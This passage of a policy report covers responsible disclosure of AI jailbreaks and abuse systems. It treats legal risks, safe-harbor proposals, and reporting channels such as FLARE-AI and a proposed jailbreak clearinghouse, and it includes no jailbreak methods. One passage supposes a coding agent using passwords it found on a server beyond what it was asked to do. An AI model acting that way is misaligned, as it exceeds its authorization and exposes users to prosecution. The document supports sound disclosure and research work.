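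The comparison is imperfect because the institute had official access before the launch, so OpenAI knew about the jailbreaks in advance, and the White House had just approved the wider release. An unexpected post from an independent jailbreaker might have alarmed officials more. Still, OpenAI told the public that the jailbreaks existed, how broad they were and how quickly testers had found them, without explaining how to reproduce them. Pliny could have asked a trusted tester to confirm the claim and then published a similar summary.

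Pliny was right to withhold the prompt from the public, whatever the motive. Withholding it from the developer too would be much harder to justify, because someone less scrupulous may find the same technique. Secrecy also leaves companies' assurances untested. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in June that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. Customers can't judge a statement like that from an unverified claim of a secret jailbreak.

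### Working with a journalist

Someone who thinks the public should know about the finding but doesn't want to publish it alone can take it to a journalist. A good reporter will look for independent evidence, ask the companies for comment and leave out details that would help a criminal. The request for comment gives a company that hasn't replied another chance to respond, and it may go to a press office that answers faster than the support staff.

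Before the discoverer shares anything sensitive, they and the reporter should agree on whether the story may name the discoverer, what it will leave out, and whether it will wait until a platform has saved its records. "Off the record" and "on background" mean different things to different people, so it is safer to write down what the reporter may publish. A discoverer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer should speak to a lawyer first, because telling a reporter will probably break it.

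A reporter can start with redacted messages and a description of the logs. The victims' file should stay with the investigator, and it is better to show any jailbreak to an independent expert, who can tell the reporter whether it works. The discoverer should ask whether the reporter plans to contact the builder. Reporters normally want a response from anyone they accuse, which is fair, but asking for one can warn the builder before the police act.

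Once a reporter has the material, the discoverer no longer decides when the story appears or how an editor words the headline. Other outlets may repeat the story without the qualifications, as happened with PromptLock. A reporter who specializes in security or fraud is more likely to get the details right and can help correct the record. The NYU researchers contacted iTnews themselves, and it published their explanation.

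### When an unanswered report justifies going public

A company's silence, such as xAI's after Barton-Cooper's email, doesn't prove that the company ignored the report. Before going public, the discoverer should check that the report went to the right address, send a reminder that gives a publication date, and try a second route, such as a coordinator, a regulator or a personal contact.

AISLE's *CNA Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary software flaws, sets out a reasonable sequence. The company contacts the vendor, or looks for a contact through CERT/CC if the vendor lists none. If nobody has acknowledged the report by day 14, it sends a follow-up. It normally publishes on day 90.

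The wait should be much shorter when people are losing money. For the dating-platform tool, a public description of the scam seems justified if neither the platform nor the payment firms have responded after a working day or two and the police have not asked for a delay. For a jailbreak, 60 days with at least one reminder is fair. When the finding is a general capability that anybody can observe, there is often no reason to wait for an answer.

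Several conditions should hold before the discoverer publishes:

- Readers could do something useful with the information, such as avoiding a scam, checking their own systems or choosing another product.
- The evidence supports each claim separately, and someone else has checked the most serious ones.
- The published version leaves out the method, harmful outputs, victims' identities and working credentials.
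- Publication will not put a victim or source in danger.

When a developer doesn't answer a report, the argument for public pressure is stronger, but the jailbreak is still just as dangerous to copy. If a developer ignores evidence that its model gives useful guidance on chemical weapons, the finder can say publicly that the model has a serious weakness, that the developer received a report on a certain date, and that it gave no substantive reply. The prompts and answers should still go only to officials and to other developers whose models may be affected.

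Naming the person behind an abuse system requires much stronger evidence than describing the system. The person named may be another victim of the same criminal, and a name usually adds little to what the public can learn from the bot's profile photographs, payment accounts and usual messages.

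## What legal risks does a reporter run, and what would safe harbors change?

Most proposals for protecting people who report AI misuse are for testers, who try out a model themselves and need assurance that they are allowed to. Someone who discovers another person's abuse system may never have used the model, but needs protection for how they obtained the evidence, how they keep it and whom they send it to. Existing safe harbors, which are promises or legal rules that good-faith research and reporting will not be punished, give that person very little protection.

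The fraud investigator in the dating-platform example has not broken any AI company's terms, but has a file of victims' names and private messages. If the investigator then asks the assistant to rebuild the tool to see if it still will, they also take on a tester's risks.

| Risk | Who mainly faces it | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Testers | Prompts that the developer's usage policy forbids |
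| Claim for breach of terms | Testers | The same prompts, or breaking a confidentiality agreement |
| Computer-misuse law | Both | Getting past an access control, or logging in to a builder's accounts |
| Copy-protection law | Testers | Getting around a technical lock on copyrighted software |
| Data-protection law | People who find someone else's system | Keeping or sharing victims' records |
| Defamation | People who find someone else's system | Naming the wrong person as the builder |
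| Breach of an employer's confidence | Insiders and professional investigators | Sending out company files without permission |

### The risks of testing a model

An account ban is the most likely penalty for a tester. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. A tester can quickly lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and companies may block the tester from opening another account with the same payment card or email address. Professional testers suffer most because they also lose access for their other work.

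The researchers also describe colleagues who chose milder subjects, or shared results only with close contacts, because they were unsure how a company would react. This evidence comes from informal conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out people who never started testing because of the risk.

Developers usually base a ban on their terms of service, which forbid much of what a safety tester has to do, such as trying to get past a safeguard. They could also sue, though that seems unlikely if the tester reports privately and harms nobody. Still, AI companies have made hostile legal arguments about testing. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

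The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the user is authorized to do. It allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. It is unsettled whether someone can break the law by typing a jailbreak into an account they are entitled to use.

The model's output can create a separate legal risk. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool believing that someone is likely to use it in an offense. A tester who posts working malware as proof therefore runs a greater risk than one who keeps it private. Creating sexual images of children is illegal even as a test, and no company's safe harbor can change that.

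### The risks of finding someone else's system

Someone who finds an abuse system by accident has usually done nothing wrong, and most of the legal danger comes from what they do next.

Breaking into the builder's server or accounts is the most serious mistake. The fraud investigator has the owner's permission to read the hacked server, but that permission does not cover accounts elsewhere. If the server holds the builder's email password or a key to an AI service, using either to look around would probably be unauthorized access in the United States and the UK, even though the account belongs to a criminal. Opening a public web folder that has no password is less risky, though the law varies between countries. It is safest to let the police handle anything that requires a login.

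AI agents have made this mistake easier to make. Someone might ask a coding agent to "investigate" a suspicious server, and the agent might try the passwords it finds there. President Trump's June 2026 order made AI-assisted intrusions a priority for federal prosecutors, so a user whose agent went further than intended would be in a difficult position.

Holding stolen data is sometimes lawful. In the EU and the UK, data-protection law would apply to the investigator's copy of the victims' file, because the investigator is working for a bank, not acting privately. The UK's Data Protection Act makes it an offense to knowingly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organization responsible for it. The Act provides a defense if doing so was necessary to prevent or detect crime, or was justified in the public interest. Giving the file to the police fits this defense far better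 than emailing it to five companies. The United States has no single equivalent, but it has federal crimes that cover stolen passwords and payment cards, and these crimes often require an intent to defraud.

American law gives publishers more protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue, because they had played no part in the recording. That ruling would help a journalist who receives a criminal's leaked logs more than it would help a person who broke into a server to get them.

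Any report that names somebody carries a risk of defamation, and the risk is greatest with a public post. Reports to the police usually have more legal protection, provided the reporter believes they are true. Writing "this account sent these requests on May 3" is safer than writing "this man is a scammer", which the logs are unlikely to prove.

The investigator also owes the bank a duty of confidence. Sending its customer records or case notes to an AI developer without permission could get the investigator fired. The bank's legal department can approve what the investigator sends, but if the employer is running the scam, a builder's colleague has no such department to ask.

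### Whistleblower protection for insiders

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing at work, mainly against dismissal and other retaliation. They are often the best protection available to a builder's colleague, but they usually don't protect an outsider who finds a criminal's server.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors and shareholders, among others. They are not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. They are also not liable for how they got the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. This would probably protect a colleague who copied the tool's code from a shared folder they could already open, but not one who guessed the builder's password.

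The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection and data protection, and some countries have extended it to other wrongdoing. It was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. People who go straight to the press generally lose its protection, except in cases such as imminent danger to the public.

American protection is patchier. California's general labor law forbids employers from retaliating against employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of law, which should cover a colleague who reports the scam to the police. SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI, adds protection for AI developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. A content reviewer whose managers ignore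 reports of romance scams would probably meet neither condition, but the general law might still protect them.

An employee may also worry that the tool's code is a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to an AI developer or a dating platform, because those are private companies. An insider with confidential documents should therefore speak to a lawyer or an authority before sending them to a company.

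In Britain, workers can reveal suspected crimes to their employer or to listed regulators, but must meet stricter conditions to tell most other people. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove this right.

### How the law treats good-faith testing

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the department also decided not to prosecute most people whose only offense was exceeding a contractual authorization. Breaking an AI company's terms alone should therefore not normally lead to a federal CFAA case.

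It is much less clear how far the policy covers AI safety tests. A tester who gets a model to write spyware can plausibly claim to have found a security flaw, but that claim is weaker if the output is romance-scam messages. HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science office that the policy did not explicitly cover some AI red teaming. The company had already urged the department to amend it. In January 2026 HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

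Even for ordinary security work, the policy is not a firm guarantee. It does not affect civil lawsuits, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out, so a company that dislikes a finding can still sue. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws, and the department could change its policy without an act of Congress.

Researchers had less success with copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the office denied an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. The head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control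 of online platforms" rather than Section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the government's telecommunications agency had supported an exemption.

In explaining its refusal, the Copyright Office clarified that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and creating new accounts do not by themselves violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. This removes most of the copyright risk for someone who only types prompts, but the developer can still ban the new account as well as the old one.

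Petitions for new exemptions in the next review closed on August 24, 2026, and the first comments on ten proposed classes are due on December 7, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Exemptions from this review will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so even a successful petition would not help anyone testing a model today.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven US states on the most advanced AI models. Four have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offense for researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized research that uses such a model.

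Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, thinks the bills may still make research harder, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. Most of the bills give the developer no reason to check whether the user has permission. A Michigan bill, for example, refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Disclose.io calls this effect an inference and concedes that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The bills also concern disasters far larger than any an ordinary test could cause. The inference is plausible, but the suspension of Claude Fable 5 probably gave developers a more immediate reason to tighten their filters.

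Connecticut's wording is the best of the ten for researchers because it defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not an attack, but a developer can still treat it as misuse of its model and close the researcher's account.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was written without a defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. A tester can't rely on that statement in court and would need to check whether a defense has since come into force.

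Portugal changed its law that same month. Researchers there can avoid punishment for unauthorized access if they do only what is needed to find a vulnerability, report it immediately and seek no improper profit. Within ten days of the fix, they must also delete any data they obtained. Belgium has had a similar protection since 2023. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages member countries to protect researchers but does not require it, so a test that is legal in Portugal may be a crime in another member country. These rules cover flaws in computer systems, so they would probably not help someone who finds that a model writes persuasive scams.

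### The safe-harbor proposals

Companies could offer many of these protections without waiting for new laws. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two public promises, one about legal action and one about accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any conflicting terms of service for that research only. If someone else took legal action against the researcher, the developer would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

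Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would offer independent review of applications for research access and a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and it would restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt the company.

Researchers would accept several duties in return:

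- They test only the systems that the developer has listed as in scope.
- They report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- They avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming users.
- If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

The proposal would cover any behavior that the developer's usage policy forbids, including writing a scam tool. Safe harbors in early 2024 mostly covered traditional security problems, such as access to someone else's account. In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor, though the researchers thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous.

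More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). The policy brief, which shares several authors with the original proposal, found that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but they had kept that pledge unevenly.

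In March 2025, 34 authors from 24 organizations returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The organizations included Google and Microsoft, though this does not mean that the companies accepted the plan. Longpre and Appel write in their summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, that developers should commit to taking no legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke the developer's rules. This would help testers considerably, because the company would need evidence of a specific breach and testers would not have to convince it of their good intentions. The group also wanted people to be able to report anonymously and still answer the developer's questions.

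### HackerOne's standard statement

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. It builds on the company's Gold Standard Safe Harbor of 2022, which covers traditional security research.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report a good-faith researcher, even one who bypassed the technical measures protecting its AI system. The company also exempts the research, on a limited basis, from terms that would restrict it. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make the researcher's good faith known, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information.

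The definition of good-faith research includes testing for an "unintended outcome", so a tester does not have to show that they found a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to make the system or its users safer. It may count against testers if they demand payment before revealing a finding, take sensitive data, cause unnecessary damage or copy the model to build a competitor.

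HackerOne says that adopting the statement does not change a program's scope, so a company could display the badge and still reject every jailbreak report. The statement also contains no equivalent of the technical safe harbor. If an automatic filter closed a tester's account, the tester could cite the exemption from the usage policy but would have no guaranteed appeal.

It is hard to find out who has adopted the statement. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, though its announcement ended with a general list of well-known customers that included Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic's bounty page listed neither of HackerOne's safe harbors. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment on the launch and reported that neither had replied by publication.

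The older safe harbor appears to have spread slowly. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of the 590 HackerOne programs visible to an ordinary researcher account, or 29%, about four years after its launch. The maker of an automated hacking tool produced the count and has not released the underlying data. HackerOne now turns on the older safe harbor by default for new programs, but administrators must turn on the AI safe harbor themselves, so it may spread even more slowly.

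The same audit found that 131 of the programs prohibited automated tools and only two expressly allowed them. Few of these programs concern AI models, but testing a model well takes many repeated attempts, which people usually run with a script. Breaking a rule against automation could give the company grounds to deny that the tester followed its policy.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

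Suppose a tester wants to show Anthropic that Claude will build the dating-platform tool. The tester gets Claude to write the whole program, runs it against a mock dating site on their own computer, and sends Anthropic the prompts and code. Anthropic replies that a short extract would have been enough and that building a working scam tool went too far.

Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy gives the company "final and sole discretion" over whether someone is acting in good faith. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if the person follows its rules, one of which is to exploit a vulnerability no further than "minimally required" to prove it. Anthropic would decide whether the complete tool broke that rule. Its promise not to sue applies only to people who made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination", so that decision would also determine whether the tester had any protection.

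The program excludes jailbreaks, and Anthropic does not say in the policy whether its promise covers the testing behind reports that people email instead. The tester should ask Anthropic for a written answer before testing.

HackerOne argues that good faith should not be "unilaterally determined by an organization". It wants the company and the researcher to try to agree, and to consult best practices and standards if they cannot. The tester could then argue that the tool never contacted a real person, and that only a complete program could show the parts working together. Anthropic could answer that the sign-up script alone would have been enough proof. Both arguments are reasonable, and HackerOne provides no arbitrator, so an unresolved dispute would have to go to court.

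The wording would matter most in court. Under a general definition of good faith, the tester could ask a judge to decide whether the test qualified. If the wording left that decision to Anthropic's sole discretion, the judge might consider only whether Anthropic had made it honestly.

HackerOne's rule has limited force because it appears in the company's explanation of safe harbors, not in the AI statement that customers adopt. A customer could adopt the statement and keep a contradictory clause in its own policy. This happened with the older safe harbor. Anthropic's former vulnerability disclosure program carried HackerOne's Gold Standard label, but its text left the judgment of good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination".

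The clause is understandable, since any criminal Anthropic catches could claim to be a researcher. Anthropic also seems very unlikely to sue a careful tester, because doing so would bring terrible publicity. But the clause gives the least reassurance to people whose findings would most embarrass the company. The 2025 proposal would be fairer, because the company could still act against a criminal with evidence that they had broken a stated rule.

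Neither wording would help a tester who ran the tool on the real dating platform. Anthropic and HackerOne's other customers cannot authorize experiments on someone else's website, and the platform's users never agreed to take part. A mock site, a few invented profiles and an extract of the code should be enough for most reports.

### Objections to safe harbors

The most common objection is that criminals would use a safe harbor as an excuse. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which the company or a court could check afterwards. The builder of the dating-platform tool contacted real victims, took their money and reported nothing to the AI developer, so calling the work research would not protect them. This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbor, since a company normally has time to investigate before it sues.

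The argument for safe harbors is less convincing for account suspensions. A developer may need to stop a suspected attack within minutes, and a tester's prompts can look exactly like a criminal's. The researchers suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve testers in advance and give them access keys that the organization would be responsible for. Alternatively, the developer could suspend the account first and hear an appeal quickly. Advance approval would suit professional researchers, but an appeal is more useful to an ordinary user who finds something by accident. Attackers could also steal the research keys, so developers would still have to monitor their use.

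A stronger objection is that a company's promise does not bind anyone else. The dating platform could sue a tester who had Anthropic's permission, and prosecutors can bring charges without a company's consent. Longpre and colleagues accept that their legal safe harbor covers only civil claims, and think reliable protection from prosecution may need a new law. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encourages protections for security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

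A company's promise can still help indirectly. CFAA cases often depend mainly on whether the person had authorization, and it is hard to prosecute someone for unauthorized access to a system whose owner has publicly authorized the research. The promise would help much less if the person were charged over the output, for example with supplying malware.

Companies can also reduce a reporter's legal risk from third parties by limiting what they share. GitHub shares the substance of a report with an affected third party only after it notifies the researcher and the third party commits not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. An AI developer could do the same when a tester's finding also affects a dating platform or another AI company.

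### Protecting people who find abuse systems

GitHub's method would not work for a report about a criminal customer, because asking the customer to promise not to sue would reveal the investigation. The developer should keep the reporter's identity from the customer unless the law requires disclosure.

Safe-harbor duties also suit testers better than people who find an abuse system someone else built. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid researchers to keep any data they collect, and Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers delete every copy. That is sensible for a tester who accidentally opens a stranger's account, but a fraud investigator who deleted the saved sessions after the first report might destroy the only evidence of who built the scam. A better rule would let the investigator keep one secure copy until the police or the bank had received the evidence, and then require the investigator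 to delete that copy.

An AI developer could address most of the remaining legal risks by adding a few sentences to its reporting page. It could promise to take no action against someone who reports a customer's abuse system in good faith, even if the evidence includes the developer's confidential material, such as a session log. It could also accept a description before asking for any files, and let the reporter warn victims, platforms and the police without its permission. The promise should exclude people who broke into a computer to get the evidence, because protecting them might encourage others to do the same.

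The developer would give up very little by offering a safe harbor, because it has no obvious reason to sue someone for identifying a criminal customer. The reporter faces larger risks from the abuse system's builder, the reporter's own employer and data-protection law, which the developer doesn't control.

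## Can one report reach everyone who needs it?

One report can't yet reach everyone who needs to know about an abuse system. A new tool called FLARE-AI may eventually make this possible for jailbreaks and other model flaws, because the recipients of those reports need much the same information. A working scam is harder to cover in a single report because the dating platform, the payment firms and the AI developer each need different facts, and none of them should receive the victims' whole file.

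### Twelve reporting systems that don't fit together

FLARE-AI grew out of the survey of reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues. They compared 12 systems, four of them run by AI developers and the rest by security organizations, incident databases and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found five recurring problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find and poorly explained. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
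- It is often unclear what a system accepts. Google, for example, defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its bounty. Systems also use incompatible categories of harm.
- The forms collect very different information, from 7 fields in OpenAI's bounty form to 53 in one from MITRE. Only CERT/CC and Google asked about public disclosure, which recipients need to know to decide what is urgent.
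- Reports tend to stay where they arrive. Eight of the systems had some process for coordinating with other organizations, but there was little sign that AI developers passed reports on to competitors.
- Only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on child sexual abuse material.

Of the three systems that allowed anonymous reports, Anthropic's appears to have been part of the disclosure program that the company has since closed. If so, only CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database remain, and neither can close a scammer's account.

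Because of these problems, reporting a flaw that affects many models takes a lot of time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

### How FLARE-AI works

The team released FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, as an open-source website. A person uses it like this:

1. They answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and brings up directions to the proper authorities.
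2. They fill in a form that shows only the fields relevant to those answers. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can use up to 30. People who don't know which model was involved can choose "unknown".
3. They download the finished report. It is in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other organizations' software can sort it.
4. They choose the recipients from a list. The site pre-selects developers, coordinators and databases that match the report.

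By default, the site doesn't store reports or require people to identify themselves. Someone can download the file and email it to a developer instead of sending anything through the site.

The last step, delivery, is still mostly a plan. The paper describes sending a report to dozens of organizations, but Zhu and colleagues say the demo delivers only to a few that have agreed to receive reports. For the others, it produces a file and a list of suggested recipients. The team does not appear to have announced wider delivery by early December.

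The most useful connection is probably the one to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating disclosure, because CERT/CC's staff can look beyond the model named in the report. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, as saying that a reporter may spot a problem in one system without checking whether other companies' products share it.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps recipients deal with them faster. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing terms and missing options they pointed out. This is decent evidence that the form is usable, but it doesn't show that developers will read the reports.

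### Does the form suit a finished scam?

The fraud investigator could easily answer the three opening questions about the dating-platform tool. It has harmed people, its builder has bad intentions, and nothing found so far suggests that it involves child sexual abuse material. Some of the optional fields would also be useful, especially the one for session identifiers.

Other fields are for describing a flaw in a model, including the steps to reproduce it, its technical cause and the access an attacker would need. In a case of capability misuse, the investigator might have nothing to enter in them. Longpre and colleagues list no dedicated field for fake profiles, the bank accounts that received the money, or a request to preserve records. The investigator could put these in the description, but software couldn't sort them there.

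FLARE-AI's choice of recipients is a bigger problem. It is meant to reach AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, so even a finished version would leave out the dating platform, the payment firms and the local police. It might also select a public incident database by default. The designers plan to give databases only public information, but the investigator should still deselect them until the dating platform has saved its records.

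FLARE-AI is therefore a good choice for reporting a jailbreak found in the saved sessions. For the scam itself, it works best as a checklist for the message to the AI developer.

### Other ways of sharing a finding

Several other arrangements share information about AI problems, but most of them do not pass it to anyone who can stop a scam.

| Arrangement | Who sees a report | Who can act on it |
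|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the reporter chooses, if they have agreed to receive reports | Developers, for their own models; coordinators, by contacting others |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI companies | The same companies, for their own models and services |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Nobody directly, though readers can check their own systems |
| OECD monitor | Anyone | Nobody directly, though governments can use it to make policy |
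| Proposed jailbreak clearinghouse | Its staff, affected developers and relevant government bodies | Developers, with the clearinghouse coordinating |

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about serious AI risks. The companies taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). SpaceX's AI division is not among them. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

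A romance scam does not clearly fit any of these, so if Anthropic bans the builder and the builder moves to ChatGPT, OpenAI may not hear about it through the Forum. The investigator should tell every developer whose model appears in the files rather than rely on one to warn the others.

The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that broad sharing would give members too many reports of little value. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing might trigger a legal duty to report. Both arguments are reasonable, but the narrow scope leaves the most common kinds of abuse without a similar channel.

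It is hard to judge how well the agreement works, even for jailbreaks. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped them improve their safeguards, but it gave no figures. This doesn't necessarily contradict Longpre and colleagues, who found little evidence of sharing, because the exchange is confidential and outsiders can't tell whether a particular report entered it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information on how much members use the channel. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers.

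Two newer efforts may help organizations exchange findings, though neither is an obvious place to report a scam. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with Nvidia, has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026).

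Incident databases can help researchers spot patterns over months or years, but that is too slow to help someone who is about to send a scammer money. The AI Incident Database collects cases that have already appeared in the news, so the investigator's private findings don't belong there yet. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that tracks AI incidents and hazards, and has written a standard framework for reporting them. When Longpre and colleagues surveyed the framework, some governments, including the Dutch, were using it to share information internally, but members of the public could not use it to submit a report.

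### The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers whose identities it had checked. Its staff would grade each report against a published standard and use outside specialists to check whether the model's answers were dangerous.

The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would help developers share defenses, for example by hosting examples of a jailbreak that they could use to train their filters. After the embargo, it would pay the finder a reward funded by the developers, help the finder publish, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

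This would help someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a single report would reach all of them and no one company could keep the report secret indefinitely. Longpre and Appel had earlier proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center with a similar aim, which would route standard reports. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes it as a kind of public clearinghouse that would also track what developers did about known flaws.

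The newer plan's identity checks could deter a builder's colleague who needs to stay anonymous. Developers would fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse would need firm rules to stop them from influencing its severity grades. Notifying governments at the same time as developers could repeat the confusion over Claude Fable 5, unless officials received the severity grade along with the jailbreak.

The clearinghouse would also do little about the dating-platform tool. It covers weaknesses in models, and the investigator mostly has information about a person. It could be expanded to share the account details of known abusers, but it would then be sharing accusations, some of them against people whose accounts had been stolen. It would need to let those people see and challenge its records.

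### Objections to sharing reports more widely

The most serious objection to any central system is that a store of working jailbreaks would be very attractive to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and avoiding it is one advantage of not storing reports. But their paper also describes features, such as status updates and bulk export, that would require somebody to keep records. A clearinghouse would have to store the prompts so that its staff could test them. It could reduce the danger by keeping the prompts separate from the rest of each report and deleting them once nobody needed them for testing.

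Sharing among companies has a different weakness, which is that members choose what they share. A developer may be slow to tell competitors about an embarrassing jailbreak, and an outsider can't tell whether it has. A finder who can report directly to several developers should.

More reports could also make matters worse. In Knight (2026), *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, warned about a flood of minor complaints and said a reporting system needs the backing of a credible organization. A bill that three members of Congress introduced in June 2026 might provide that backing. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, to set standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them, which would have the same storage problem.

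Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that AI models can now find software flaws about as well as almost any researcher. In Valsorda's view, the hard part is working out which reports are real, and secrecy matters less because attackers can run the same models.

This is a good argument against sending developers large numbers of unchecked findings, but a much weaker one against reporting an abuse system. More computing won't give the dating platform a list of the tool's fake accounts if the list exists only on one hacked server. The investigator's evidence is valuable because nobody else has it, and the AI developer can check it against its own records in minutes.

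### Who should hear about the dating-platform tool, and when

No standard sets out whom the investigator should tell or in what order. The order below is a judgment based on who can prevent the most harm soonest and which evidence is easiest to lose. It assumes the investigator finds the tool on a Monday morning, the tool is still taking money, and its configuration file contains a key for a commercial AI model that writes the messages to victims.

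The investigator should first write one private record of the case, listing the evidence, how they obtained it, all times in UTC and anything still uncertain. Every message can draw on this record and use the same case number, so recipients can compare what they know. Before sending anything, the investigator should check that the server's owner has kept a copy and get approval from the bank's legal department. Meanwhile, the bank can look for its own customers among the victims and try to stop their next payments.

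| When | Recipient | What to send | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
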